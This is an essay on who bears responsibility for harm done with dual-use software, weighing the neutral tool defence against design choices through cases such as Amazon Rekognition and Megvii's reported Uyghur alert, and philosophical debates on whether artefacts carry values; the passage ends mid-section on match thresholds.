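# Who is responsible for harm done with dual-use software: the "neutral tool" defence and the designer's choice of use

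## The defence and the charge

Dual-use software can serve both acceptable and harmful ends. Facial recognition software, for example, can unlock a phone, help police trace a lost child, or pick members of a minority out of a crowd. When such software contributes to discrimination or spying, the company behind it often argues that it built a general-purpose tool and is not responsible for harm that users choose to do with it. This is the neutral tool defence. Critics reply that the maker had already chosen a use when it decided what the product does, how it behaves by default and which customers to seek. In 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled on when a supplier is liable for what its customers do, in Cox v. Sony and Cisco v. Doe.

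The maker is the company or person that designs and supplies the software, and the designers are the individuals who make the design choices. The customer is the employer, landlord, agency or person that obtains and uses the software. The people the software scores, matches or monitors often have no dealings with the maker.

### Two senses of "dual use"

The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes items with both civil and military uses. The European Union's Regulation 2021/821, cited by the philosopher Hähnel (2024) in *Conceptualizing dual use*, defines dual-use items this way and expressly includes software. Encryption was the first information technology to fall under such rules. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter write in *Creative Uses of IT* that the United States restricted its export after the Second World War, when its uses were mostly military, and exempted mass-market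 products once civilians wanted it too.

The life sciences gave the term a broader sense, in which an item is dual-use if it can do good or harm, whoever is using it. Riebe and colleagues attribute the shift to access, because states kept nuclear technology to themselves, while a small group can get hold of a pathogen. Military use and harmful use don't always coincide. A program that screens tenants may have no military use and still shut people out of housing, and an army may use encryption to protect a field hospital. The broad sense is the more useful one for discrimination and spying, but Hähnel remarks that a list of items based on risk alone could extend to knives and computers. Calling a product dual-use therefore establishes that it can do harm, but not who made that harm more likely.

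On Hähnel's account, a thing becomes dual-use only if a user for whom it was not meant intends to misuse it. That fits a terrorist who steals a virus from a laboratory, but it is a poor fit for a police force that orders an alarm to detect members of a minority and then uses it for that purpose. A maker who calls every harmful use a misuse assumes part of what the defence needs to show.

### What software changes

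Makers like to compare their software to paint, pipes or ovens. Software differs from all of these, and some of the differences favour the makers while others favour their critics.

Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed eleven members of a project that makes deepfake software, which replaces one person's likeness in a video with another's. Anyone may download the project's code, change it and pass on copies at almost no cost. The leaders discussed a filter against pornography, but many members saw no point because a user could simply remove it.

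Customers also configure the software. Face-matching software scores how alike two faces are, and somebody must set the score at which it reports a match. The American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, on photographs of members of Congress and got false matches with police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had used the default setting. The company added, in a reply that appears in BGR's *Amazon's Response To Its Mugshot AI Labeling Congressmen As Criminals*, that nobody should throw away an oven because a wrong temperature could burn the pizza. Customers can change the setting, but Amazon chose the default, and BGR pointed out that a police force might leave it unchanged.

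Unlike a paint manufacturer, a software maker can change its product after selling it, and often runs it on its own machines. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, describes this as an inside-out supply chain, in which the customer's data passes through many parties while each supplier keeps control of its own system. Elon Musk's company xAI has this kind of control over its chatbot, Grok. In January 2026 several governments protested that Grok was producing sexualised images of women and children, as Semafor reported in *AI chatbot Grok under fire for sexual images* (2026). Musk warned that users who made illegal content would suffer the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, which places responsibility on the user, as the neutral tool defence does. But Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, also quotes him as saying that if something unexpected happens, "we fix the bug immediately", which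 xAI can do because it still controls Grok.

### One engine, three products

A company might sell the same face-matching engine to three customers. The engine measures facial features and estimates how likely two photographs are to show the same person. A phone manufacturer uses it to compare the face in front of the camera with the owner's stored face. A missing-children unit uses it to search a large collection of photographs for possible matches to one photograph. Microsoft says its own face-matching service does this in an application called Photo Missing Children. The third customer, a police force, wants its street cameras to raise an alert whenever a member of a certain ethnic group walks past.

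Unlike the phone and the missing-children search, the alert needs a function that reports ethnicity. Comparing two faces doesn't show which group a person belongs to, so someone has to decide that ethnicity is a category worth reporting and build that function, usually by training the software on faces that people have labelled. Most of the code may still be the same, and a salesperson could truthfully call all three products face recognition.

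The Chinese company Megvii resembles this invented firm. It advertises face unlock for smartphones alongside systems that analyse city camera images for public safety. *Facial recognition aids police efforts* (He, 2019) reported that Megvii's software had helped police find missing elderly people, and that a rival system from Tencent had helped locate four children missing for a decade. IPVM, which covers the video surveillance industry, found a 2018 test report on the website of the Chinese technology company Huawei (*Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms*, 2020). The report listed dozens of "basic functions" of Megvii's system running on Huawei equipment. The system passed the test for one of these, a "Uyghur alert". The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people of western China whom the state has detained in large numbers.

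Both companies acknowledged that the document was real, according to a Washington Post report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpts. Huawei said that it supplied only "general-purpose products" and that the test had not been applied in the real world. Megvii said that its products were "not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups". The document is good evidence that the function existed, but it does little to show that any police force used this version of it. Accusations against Megvii call for particular caution because, according to Fortune (2019), Human Rights Watch had wrongly linked its software to a police surveillance app in Xinjiang and had issued a correction.

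### The defence, step by step

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that sells Rekognition, gave a full version of the defence in *Some quick thoughts on the public discussion regarding facial recognition*. New technology always carries risks, each organisation that employs it must act responsibly, and the world would be much the poorer if someone had stopped people from buying computers because a computer can do harm. As an argument it runs like this:

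1. The product is a general means: it can serve many ends, some acceptable and some harmful.
2. Which end it serves depends on what its users freely choose to do.
3. Responsibility for a harm rests with the person who freely chose to do it, and does not pass back to someone who supplied a general means.
4. So the maker is not responsible for the harm that users do with the product.

Anyone who accepts the first three steps has to accept the fourth. But in practice makers draw on at least seven claims, and a person can accept some and reject others.

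- Tools carry no values. Philosophers call this the value-neutrality thesis. If it is true, nothing about the engine itself can count against its maker. Quinn and Colaner (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Value-Neutrality Thesis*, take it up because the creator of one face-swapping program said it would be wrong to condemn the technology.
- Users choose the uses. This is a claim of fact about where the decisive choice happens. One of the deepfake developers told Widder and colleagues that blaming the project would be like blaming the people who make the paint and the canvas.
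- A user's free choice takes responsibility off the maker. Here the claim is moral, and it does not follow from the factual one. Someone who sells petrol to a man shouting that he will burn down a house leaves the choice to him, and few people would call the seller blameless.
- The product has lawful uses. That is a strong reason not to ban the engine. Whether it also protects a maker who advertises the unlawful use is a further question.
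- Knowing of a wrong is not helping it. A company with thousands of customers can be sure that some of them behave badly, and ordinary supply to all of them does not make it their accomplice.
- The customer made the decision. The software produced a score or an alert, and an officer, landlord or employer acted on it.
- The maker could not have prevented the harm. Either the code is out of its hands, or somebody else would have built the same thing. Several of the deepfake developers relied on this, one of them with the remark that "this genie's out of the bottle".

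Some of these claims are hard to reconcile. AWS said that it bars customers who break its rules, which include a ban on illegal discrimination. Another Amazon executive, Teresa Carlson, said of government agencies that "we often don't know everything they're actually utilizing the tool for". Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, set the two statements side by side, and IEEE Spectrum's *Automated Facial Recognition* asked how Amazon would ever find out about abuse. A maker can plead ignorance of how customers use its product or say that it polices them, but each defence weakens the other. The claim about inevitability has nothing to do with neutrality. If it worked at all, it would equally excuse the maker of a thoroughly biased product.

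People who make the defence can be sincere, and some later come to doubt it. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), a practitioner recalls the excitement over an early open-source face recognition system, and describes arguing that technology is neutral and that only its users are good or bad. "That was my excuse," the practitioner admits. The practitioner also says the team did not anticipate that government agencies would use the technology against citizens. If this is right, the team's fault was failing to foresee this use, which is less serious than building the system for the agencies.

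### The charge, step by step

1. Before any customer acts, the maker has chosen the product's functions, defaults, training data, customers and advertising.
2. Those choices can shape the product for a particular use, by making that use easier than others or by offering it to the people who want it. This is the product's target use.
3. Whoever shapes a product for a harmful use, and knows or ought to know that it is harmful, shares responsibility when someone else carries it out.
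4. So where the harmful use was the target use, the maker shares responsibility for the harm.

Every product has defaults, including the phone unlock, so step 1 is undeniable but proves little. The argument depends on step 2, which requires evidence about a particular product, and step 3, a moral principle that a defender can dispute. Critics also sometimes overstate the conclusion. It leaves the police force fully responsible for what the police force does, and it applies to the missing-children search only if something in that product points towards a harmful use. Both arguments can therefore be right about the same company, each for a different product.

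The charge requires identifying the maker, which can be difficult. Huawei's French branch said the company had no part in the "application layers" that define how the technology is used. Megvii said its products were not designed to label ethnic groups. Neither reply identifies who made the Uyghur alert. This pattern is common. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often saw questions about harm as outside their power or their job. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) attributes this to modular construction, in which each supplier answers for the component it controls and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

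### Three routes to harm

Software can do harm by working as its designers intended. An alert that correctly identifies members of an ethnic group is harmful because it works, and making it more accurate increases the harm. The maker's best reply is that the customer asked for the function, but this concedes that someone built it to order.

The software can also err more often for one group than for others. Suppose the missing-children search returns more false matches for dark-skinned children, so that police question more of their parents. No user chose this, so the defence that "users choose the uses" does not answer it. Responsibility depends on who could have measured the error rates and whether they told the customer.

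Someone can also divert the product from its purpose, for example by loading the missing-children system with photographs of demonstrators. The "neutral tool" defence was made for this case. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* gives the classic example of a person who makes a pipe that someone else turns into a gun. But the maker's position is weaker if the diversion was easy to predict and easy to block.

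Harm from faults and harm from misuse need different remedies. Widder and colleagues found that open code helps outsiders find and fix faults in a program but does little to stop people from putting a working program to bad use. One program can also cause both kinds of harm. In The Standard's *Huawei and Megvii tested software to alert police to Uighurs report says*, IPVM's John Honovich doubts that software can recognise ethnicity accurately even in perfect conditions. If he is right, a Uyghur alarm would wrong the people it was built to find and many others it flagged by mistake.

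### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" can mean that a maker deserves moral blame, that a court can hold it liable, or that it owes something to the people harmed. Blame depends on what the maker knew, intended or carelessly overlooked, while liability depends on local law, so a maker can be blameworthy without being liable, or liable without being blameworthy. IPVM notes that the ethnic alert is legal inside China, but that doesn't settle whether building it was wrong.

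A duty to repair can exist without either. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm from AI systems that many firms help supply. Recourse halts the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it and prevention stops it before it happens. For a false match, these would mean withdrawing the alert, clearing the person's record, paying for the night in a cell and changing the system so that the error does not recur. The police hold the record, but only the engine's maker can retrain the engine. The maker may have a duty to do so even if nobody could have foreseen the fault.

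A maker is directly liable for its own breach of the law, such as selling a product with an unlawfully dangerous design. It is secondarily liable for a wrong that someone else carried out, for instance because it encouraged the wrong or knowingly helped. "We did not do it" is a relevant reply to a claim of secondary liability, though not always a sufficient one, but it does not address a claim about the maker's own design.

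Several parties can share responsibility for the same harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes leaving the user primarily responsible and dividing the rest according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Those shares can differ widely, as the Uyghur alert shows. The system in the test ran on graphics chips from the US company NVIDIA, which anyone can buy and which have many other uses. IPVM could not establish whether NVIDIA knew of this use, but whoever wrote the function that reports "Uyghur" must have known.

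## Are tools morally neutral?

The broadest of the seven claims that makers draw on is the value-neutrality thesis, according to which only the uses of an artefact have moral value, not the artefact itself. A knife can peel an orange for a starving person or kill an innocent one, and neither use makes the knife itself good or bad.

Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis that technology is value-neutral. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, observes that developers and the public still commonly accept it, perhaps partly because critics had no satisfactory answer to the explicit argument for it in Joseph Pitt's *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”* (2014).

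### The argument for neutrality

Pitt begins by defining a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves that person to act. By this definition, people who say they value ending poverty but do nothing about it do not hold that value. Steel and concrete neither endorse anything nor act, so values seem to belong to people, not artefacts.

Anyone who thinks a tool can contain values has to say whose values they are. The football stadium at Virginia Tech, Pitt's university, may mean prestige to the university's president, pride to its students and a professional career to its players. These are all people's values, and nothing about the stadium makes one of them the stadium's own. Anyone who holds this view also has to say where in the object the value is. Suppose an official orders a low bridge out of racial prejudice. The engineer's drawing will show the bridge's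 height, but it will also show the depth of the roadbed, and nothing in the drawing distinguishes the number chosen out of prejudice from the one chosen for engineering reasons.

Pitt accepts that people make value-laden decisions at every stage from the first idea to marketing and sales, but argues that there are so many that singling out one value as the finished product's would be arbitrary. An F-16 fighter can delight a crowd by flying over a football match, or it can kill, and people decide which it does. Pitt therefore concludes that the claim that technology is value-laden is either false or trivially true of everything people make.

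The neutrality thesis depends heavily on the definition of a value. If a value is an act of endorsing, no object could have one, and no example could count against the thesis. Heyndels (2023) replies in *Technology and Neutrality* that a value is what people endorse, such as fairness or loyalty, and not the act of endorsing it. On that definition, it at least makes sense to ask whether a park bench goes against fairness, and examples can help to settle the question.

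### The low bridges

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) gives the best-known example. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, built about two hundred low overpasses across Long Island's parkways. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses. According to Winner, Moses kept the overpasses low to limit access to his park at Jones Beach for people who relied on buses, many of them poor or Black.

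The story may not be true. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls it counterfactual and compares its spread to a game of Chinese whispers. Winner took it from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and Caro based it on interviews with one of Moses's engineers, Sidney Shapiro, and with a regional planner, Lee Koppelman, who spoke almost half a century after the event. Joerges also argues that all parkways of the period had low bridges. The planning historian Thomas Campanella checked this by comparing the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways, and found that Moses's were substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. But NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reports that Campanella also found evidence against the story. The design copied earlier parkways in Westchester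 County, and all the early American parkways banned commercial traffic, including buses.

A racist motive for Moses's low bridges is plausible but unproven. The measurements suggest that the bridges were unusually low, but the only evidence of why is Shapiro's recollection. The ban on buses makes the motive harder to judge, because Moses did not need low bridges to keep buses out while the ban lasted. However, a later government could lift a ban much more easily than it could raise two hundred bridges.

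The philosophical argument doesn't depend on whether Moses really ordered low bridges out of prejudice. Heyndels reads the neutrality thesis as the claim that artefacts cannot embody values, so a merely possible case of one that does would refute it. Pitt's answer is that even if Moses did order them for that reason, the prejudice was his, and the bridges are bricks and stones at a certain height. If a manufacturer had responded by designing lower and cheaper buses, nobody would say that Moses's values had passed into the buses.

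This is a good reply to the word "embody", but it does not address Winner's more practical point that someone fixed the height before any driver chose to use the road, and the height determined who could get through. Winner also gives a better-documented case from Chicago in the 1880s. Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. By then unskilled workers had replaced the skilled moulders who had organised a union, and the union was gone. Asking only whether the workers used the machines well would miss why McCormick bought them. However, McCormick was the customer, so the case shows a purpose behind the choice of a machine but is not evidence against its maker.

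### Designing for a value

In *Can Technology Embody Values?*, Van de Poel and Kroes (2014) try to specify when an artefact embodies a value. They limit embodied value to value that matters for its own sake, such as safety, and that results from features the designers included on purpose. They exclude instrumental value, meaning usefulness for some further end, because defenders of neutrality already accept that tools are useful. They also exclude value unrelated to design, such as that of a rare stamp or the guillotine that killed Louis XVI.

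Their main example is a sea dike, whose function is to protect the land behind it from flooding. Engineers can hardly describe that function without mentioning safety, which appears in the design requirements and the legal norms. A knife's function, by contrast, is to cut. Cutting bread may keep someone alive, but survival is not part of what a knife is for. So an artefact embodies a value if its designed features can help to bring that value about in suitable circumstances, and if they can do so because people designed it for that value. An artefact can embody a value that is never realised. For example, a speed bump embodies traffic safety even if someone installs it on a racetrack to make the driving harder.

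The test also applies to bad purposes, and it requires both the purpose and a design that can achieve it. If Moses's bridges had been too high to stop a bus, there would be reason to condemn his intention but not the bridges.

A general face-matching engine is more like the knife under this test. Van de Poel and Kroes discuss a closer parallel, the hygrometer, which measures humidity. A museum may use one to protect its paintings, but protecting paintings is not the hygrometer's function, though it might be the function of a hypothetical "museum hygrometer" made specially for that purpose. Likewise, an engine that scores how alike two faces are has no particular victim or beneficiary built into it. An alert that reports a person's ethnicity to the police, however, is a special product, and its makers can hardly explain what it is for without mentioning that it singles out a group. The neutrality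 thesis may therefore hold for the engine but not for the alert.

Pitt could accept all of these descriptions and still disagree. He could say that "engineers designed the dike for safety" describes what the engineers wanted and how well they succeeded, and that "the dike embodies safety" adds only a metaphor. Van de Poel and Kroes answer that people can have reasons to admire or abhor an object beyond their reasons for judging its designers, and their example is the gas chambers of the Nazi camps. Many readers will share that reaction, but it is hard to prove that they abhor the object itself rather than what people did with it. Van de Poel and Kroes's own account also makes the object's value depend on a human purpose.

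In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, Klenk (2021) objects that if an artefact's values come from its designers' intentions, outsiders can't easily know those values, and the values can never change. He instead explains these values by the artefact's affordances, the actions it makes more likely.

### Reading values off the object

In response to Pitt's demand that critics point to the value, Miller proposes a test. An artefact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to effectively perform a function laden with that value, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. The furnaces of the Nazi death camps had extra chambers to speed up the burning and did not keep the ashes of different bodies apart, a design that an ordinary crematorium has no use for. A milder example is the high bars that divide some city benches into single seats, which make sense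 as a way to stop homeless people from sleeping there.

The advantage of this test is that it doesn't require a confession from the designer. An investigator who finds a function labelled "Uyghur alert" can ask the maker for another reasonable purpose that would justify it, and saying "our products are general-purpose" doesn't provide one. But the test identifies only features with a single plausible rationale, and Miller is clear that artefacts can embody values in other ways. He mentions an HP camera that, in a 2009 video, followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. No feature of the camera had exclusion as its purpose. He thinks the failure reveals what its makers tacitly assumed about their customers, which is possible, though poor testing would explain it just as well.

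Pitt's other complaint was that the claim is trivial, because every human decision is value-laden. Miller replies that decisions built into artefacts last longer than other decisions. American attitudes to race changed a great deal after Moses's time, but in Winner's account, Moses's bridges kept blocking buses. Nobody intends to exclude wheelchair users from the New York subway today, but making all of it accessible would mean digging much of it up.

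This argument can apply to software, even though a maker can change a program overnight, because old programs can be surprisingly hard to replace. Miller cites a 2016 US government report that computers from the 1970s, using eight-inch floppy disks, still helped to control the country's nuclear weapons. The people who wrote such systems have usually left, and their successors don't fully know why the code does what it does. A carelessly chosen threshold in a face-matching system could survive in the same way. Pitt can still reply that durability shows only that a decision's effects last, just as a generous will has effects after its signer's death without the paper itself being generous.

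Heyndels thinks that both men have missed the underlying mistake. Pitt looks at a bridge, sees bricks and pavement, and asks what colour the values are. But a bridge also has a function, which no list of materials, weights and dimensions includes. People make artefacts to do something, which is why a hammer can be a bad hammer or a car can malfunction, while a boulder can do neither. Researchers can still investigate functions. Historians examine what Moses ordered, and sociologists study what a religious object does for a community whose members may never have thought about its function. If researchers can establish that a bench's function is to keep homeless people away, they have also found the value.

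This seems to be the best answer to the demand to see the value, because it explains what kind of evidence would count. It also concedes a good deal to Pitt, since Heyndels traces the values in artefacts to what people intended or culpably failed to notice, and holds that humans are the proper targets of blame. Pitt could accept both points and keep his preferred wording. The two sides then differ less about the facts than about whether "the bench is hostile to homeless people" is literally true or shorthand for a statement about the council and its designers.

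### Cheaper options and mixed potential

In 2014, the philosopher David Morrow gave a different argument, which doesn't assume that tools contain values. He took the neutrality thesis to mean, roughly, that a technology does harm on balance only if its users have vicious preferences, and argued that this is false. A new tool changes how much people gain or lose from each option. It can make everyone benefit more from refusing to cooperate, or make a short-sighted choice more tempting, so that people with ordinary motives end up doing worse than before.

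For example, a police officer who wanted to know who had attended a demonstration used to have to send colleagues to watch it. With a face-matching system, the officer can search the footage in minutes, and may do so merely out of curiosity. Pitt would answer that the officer still chose to search, since machines don't make anyone do anything. That is true, but Morrow's point is about what people can be expected to choose, which a maker can often predict. Morrow's point weakens the idea that users alone determine what end a product serves, but it doesn't show that the officer is any less free.

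Luciano Floridi's "double-charge" thesis, from 2023, is that technologies are never neutral because they have the potential for both good and evil, though seldom in equal measure, and that design affects the balance. Defenders of neutrality also accept that a tool can serve good and bad ends, but Floridi adds that the two potentials are seldom equal. If they always cancelled out, something like neutrality would survive, but Heyndels doubts that anyone could calculate the balance, or that it would be zero every time. A maker who says that a product "can be used for good or ill" therefore leaves out how the potential for good compares with the potential for harm.

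### From the neutral object to the innocent maker

Suppose that Pitt is right and no artefact ever has a value. For a maker to get from there to its own innocence, the reasoning has to go something like this:

1. Artefacts have no values; only people do.
2. So when someone does harm with an artefact, the fault lies with people and not with the artefact.
3. So the fault lies with the people who used it.
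4. So the maker is not at fault.

The mistake is in moving from step 2 to step 3. In step 2, "people" includes everyone involved, but in step 3 it means only the users. Even if objects are neutral, that doesn't justify leaving the others out. The slogan that guns don't kill but people do has the same gap, because "people" includes gunmakers. Oberdiek (1990), in *Technology*, noted that on this view only end-users have control, so scientists and engineers have little responsibility for what they invent.

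Pitt's own essay doesn't support using the neutrality of tools to excuse their makers. He imagines a driver whose brakes fail and who hits a child. He says it is no use blaming the brakes, because either the driver neglected them or whoever installed or inspected them did a bad job. He adds that the people who designed and made the car are also responsible for its proper function. Pitt suspects that people deny neutrality to escape responsibility by blaming the machine. If all the values are in people, they are in the people who choose the product's functions and customers as much as in those who buy it. The charge against makers starts from those choices, and a critic could take its first step almost word for word from Pitt.

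A defender of the argument could reply that faulty brakes are a defect, and that perhaps makers are responsible for defects while users are responsible for what they do with a product that works. This is a respectable position, and it would explain why a knife manufacturer must replace a loose handle but is not responsible for a stabbing. However, it relies on a principle about how one person's free choice affects another's responsibility. That principle needs its own defence, because whether it is true does not depend on whether tools are morally neutral. It also has the odd result that the maker of an ethnic alert would be responsible only if the alert failed, and not if it worked perfectly.

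Miller gives the example of Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who presented himself at the Nuremberg trials as a man who had dealt with the technical side of buildings and left politics to others. In his memoirs, Speer admitted exploiting the "often blind devotion" of technicians to their tasks. He linked this devotion to the seeming moral neutrality of technology. Even if he was right that buildings are neutral, that would not have helped him, because the court was judging what he had done.

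Miller goes further and argues that the truth of the thesis itself has practical consequences. He reasons that if death camps were neutral, they would have to have good uses as well as bad ones, and an engineer would have to weigh these before refusing to build one. This doesn't follow. Someone can hold that a death camp furnace has no moral value and also that nobody may build it, because the builder would be taking part in the killing. An object can be neutral even if its likely uses are mostly bad, and its neutrality doesn't require an engineer to weigh those uses before refusing to build it.

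### What a value-laden object proves

A tool's harmful effects do not prove that its maker is guilty, though critics can treat them as proof. Winner describes a counterexample. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in a single pass. It cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but at more than $50,000 each it suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had been lost. Winner calls the harvester an embodiment of a social order that rewards some people and punishes others. He also reports that two people who studied the controversy explicitly said its original developers had no wish to concentrate the industry.

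Buildings and buses that shut out disabled people are a harder case. Winner attributes them to long neglect rather than anyone's active intention. An architect in 1920 who put steps at an entrance was doing what everyone did, and it would be harsh to single that architect out. An architect who builds the same steps today has much less excuse, because after decades of campaigning by disabled people, a competent designer ought to know better. Heyndels likewise allows that when a technology unintentionally adds to inequality, ignorance is sometimes culpable and sometimes not.

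According to Heyndels, later use can also count towards the value an artefact embodies. If people mostly put a well-meant invention to bad use, it may come to embody a bad value. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people. Its later history can't show what he intended in the 1860s, though it may affect what someone who sells it today should expect.

Designers can also have a purpose that their product does not embody. If Honovich is right to doubt that software can recognise ethnicity accurately, a Uyghur alarm might fail van de Poel and Kroes's proposed test, because it would lack the capacity to do what its designers wanted. Their purpose would be no better for that. A good purpose does not clear a maker of all responsibility, either. A search tool for missing children may embody the safety of children as plainly as a dike embodies the safety of a town, but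 its maker may still have neglected to check whether it sends the police to the wrong families. Van de Poel and Kroes hold that designers should try to anticipate how people will actually use what they make, and monitor the results.

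## How design choices select a use

Even if tools are morally neutral, someone decides what each one does. The same face-matching engine can go into a phone lock, a search for missing children or an alert that flags people by ethnicity. Whoever builds one of these products rules out many of the engine's other uses before a customer receives it. Philosophers of technology describe this narrowing in terms of either the plan for use that comes with a product or the actions the product makes easy.

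### Plans for use

Vermaas and Houkes (2003), in *Developing Plans of Use*, argue that design begins with a goal that users have, before the step engineers usually describe, which is turning a list of required functions into a device. In their account, designers mainly produce a use plan, a series of actions for reaching that goal, at least one of which involves handling the product. For a blow-dryer, the plan is to fetch it, plug it in, switch it on, move it over wet hair, switch it off and put it away. The designers work out the plan, describe a device with the physical capacities the plan requires, and communicate the plan to users. Then they watch how some users handle the device, and revise the plan, the device or the instructions if those users miss the goal.

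On this account, a product's function is whatever capacity the designers believe will make the plan for using it succeed. Spreading sawdust isn't a saw's function, because no plan for using a saw has sawdust as its goal. Winning market share isn't its function either, even if that is the manufacturer's main aim. This separates what a maker hopes to gain from what it equips its customers to do. A firm that builds an ethnic alert purely for money, and has nothing against the group, has still supplied a plan for finding the group's members.

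Users usually need more than a device and a statement of its function. Airport staff, for example, also need to learn how to use an explosive detector. Vermaas and Houkes say that designers convey the plan for using a product through demonstrations, advertising, training and manuals, which makes these part of designing. An investigator who wants to know what a product is for should therefore read the sales brochure as well as the code.

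The account also clarifies the word "misuse". Vermaas and Houkes call a use "proper" if it follows the designers' plan, and "rational" if the user has good reason to think it will work. Using a blow-dryer's noise to soothe a baby is rational but improper. Drying your hair in the shower is neither rational nor proper. "Proper" has no moral meaning here, so a police force that switches on an ethnic alert and questions the people the alert picks out is using the product properly.

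Vermaas and Houkes concede that their account seems to fit software less well, because software designers may concentrate on what a program can do and leave others to plan how it will be used. A company that sells only a face-comparison engine is in this position. When a product is a component, they say, its designers give the plan for using it to the people who design the larger product. The engine's maker explains to the phone manufacturer how to compare two faces, and the manufacturer works out what the phone's owner should do. *Use Plans* (2020), a handbook chapter on the approach, discusses another criticism, that people often respond to the situation in front of them instead of following a plan.

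### What a product makes easy

The idea of an affordance accounts better for users who improvise. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word for what an environment offers an animal. A ledge at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but not to a toddler. In *How Artifacts Afford*, Davis wants designers and critics to ask how an object affords an action, for whom and under what circumstances. A search across a million faces lets an officer with a password trace a stranger, but it affords the stranger nothing.

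Affordances also come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* reports the majority view that people can use an artefact for certain goals but not for others, or only "with far more difficulty". Someone could misuse the missing-children search to sort a crowd by ethnicity, by comparing every face with photographs of an ethnic group and guessing from the scores. This would be slow and give poor results. The ethnic alert does the same job continuously and automatically. Saying only that both products "can" serve this end leaves out the differences in speed, quality and effort, which are most of what a police force would care about when choosing between them.

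An investigator can test what a product makes easy without knowing what anyone at the company intended. But these affordances can't show what the maker intended. A harmful action may be easy because the designers wanted it to be, because they never thought about it, or because no one could make the useful action easy without making the harmful one easy too. The use plan, if one can be found, is better evidence of the maker's aims.

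### The task

In the usual engineering scheme, a client brings a need, and engineers translate it into functional requirements, then specifications, then a blueprint. The client sets the ends and the engineers supply the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces the value-neutrality thesis to this picture, but considers the scheme's starting point, a client with a need, its biggest idealisation. Only a minority of design tasks begin with a customer who wants a particular artefact, and engineers define many tasks themselves. A maker who thought of a product and then looked for buyers can't say that the buyers chose its purpose. A maker who builds a product because a police force ordered it has still chosen to accept the order.

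Some of the narrowing may happen in research, before any company is involved. In 2025 Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, the number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents that the team examined more closely, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. This concentration on people is striking because computer vision can also guide cars or help to model the climate.

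With a sample of 100, sampling error means the true share of papers could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, which doesn't much affect the conclusion. A more important caveat is that extracting data about humans, as the phone lock and the missing-children search both do, isn't the same as spying on them. The conference also grew a great deal over those decades, so the fivefold rise in the count doesn't by itself show that researchers turned towards surveillance. The team criticises papers for calling people "objects". The word may well obscure what the research is for, but it is also the field's ordinary term for anything a program picks out of an image.

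404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* quotes the study's 2023 draft as concluding that computer vision is "not merely a neutral pursuit of knowledge". That seems a fair description of where the field's work ends up. It is much weaker evidence about any individual researcher, because a patent that cites a paper shows how somebody else used it, possibly years later.

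### Data and labels

A program can report only the categories that somebody gave it. A 2018 paper on recognising ethnicity from faces, by four researchers in Australia and China, shows what it takes to create them. The researchers photographed 300 students at a Chinese university for ethnic minorities, 100 each from the Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean groups, in ideal poses and lighting. They then looked for the part of the face that best predicted the group, and reached 78% accuracy with an area covering the eyes, nose and mouth. According to IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*, the researchers found that the facial regions they had identified were "not suitable for general face recognition".

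Wiley, the publisher, at first defended the paper as being "about a specific technology, not any application of that technology". This is the neutral tool defence applied to research, and it is hard to accept here. The researchers collected data to tell three minorities apart, and by their own account the result was no good for recognising individuals. They did suggest a peaceful use, in anthropology, and IPVM doesn't show that any police force used this work. Curtin University in Australia, where one of them worked, later found that he had not obtained the students' informed consent.

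Commercial products have had such labels too. In the 2018 test report on Huawei's website, Megvii's system passed a test for determining "ethnicity" as part of its "face attribute analysis", separately from the "Uyghur alert". IPVM also reports that China's three largest makers of security cameras, Hikvision, Dahua and Uniview, all offered Uyghur recognition, and that it had identified a dozen police departments deploying such technology. Huawei later said it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group.

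An alert points to a particular use more strongly than an attribute field does. A field that records ethnicity next to other attributes might end up in a table of visitor statistics. An alert uses the label to prompt action, by notifying someone who can respond when a member of one named group appears.

Ethnic labels in a maker's data aren't always a bad sign, however. A maker who wants to know whether its engine makes more mistakes with one group than with another needs test photographs sorted by group. Testing for discrimination therefore starts with the same kind of labelling as an ethnic alert. In a fairness test, though, the maker uses the labels only in the laboratory, and the product it ships reports only whether two faces match.

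### Thresholds and false matches

The similarity score at which face-matching software reports a match is its threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly reports as matches. A search compares one photograph with every face in a gallery, so the errors add up:

expected false matches per search = gallery size × false match rate

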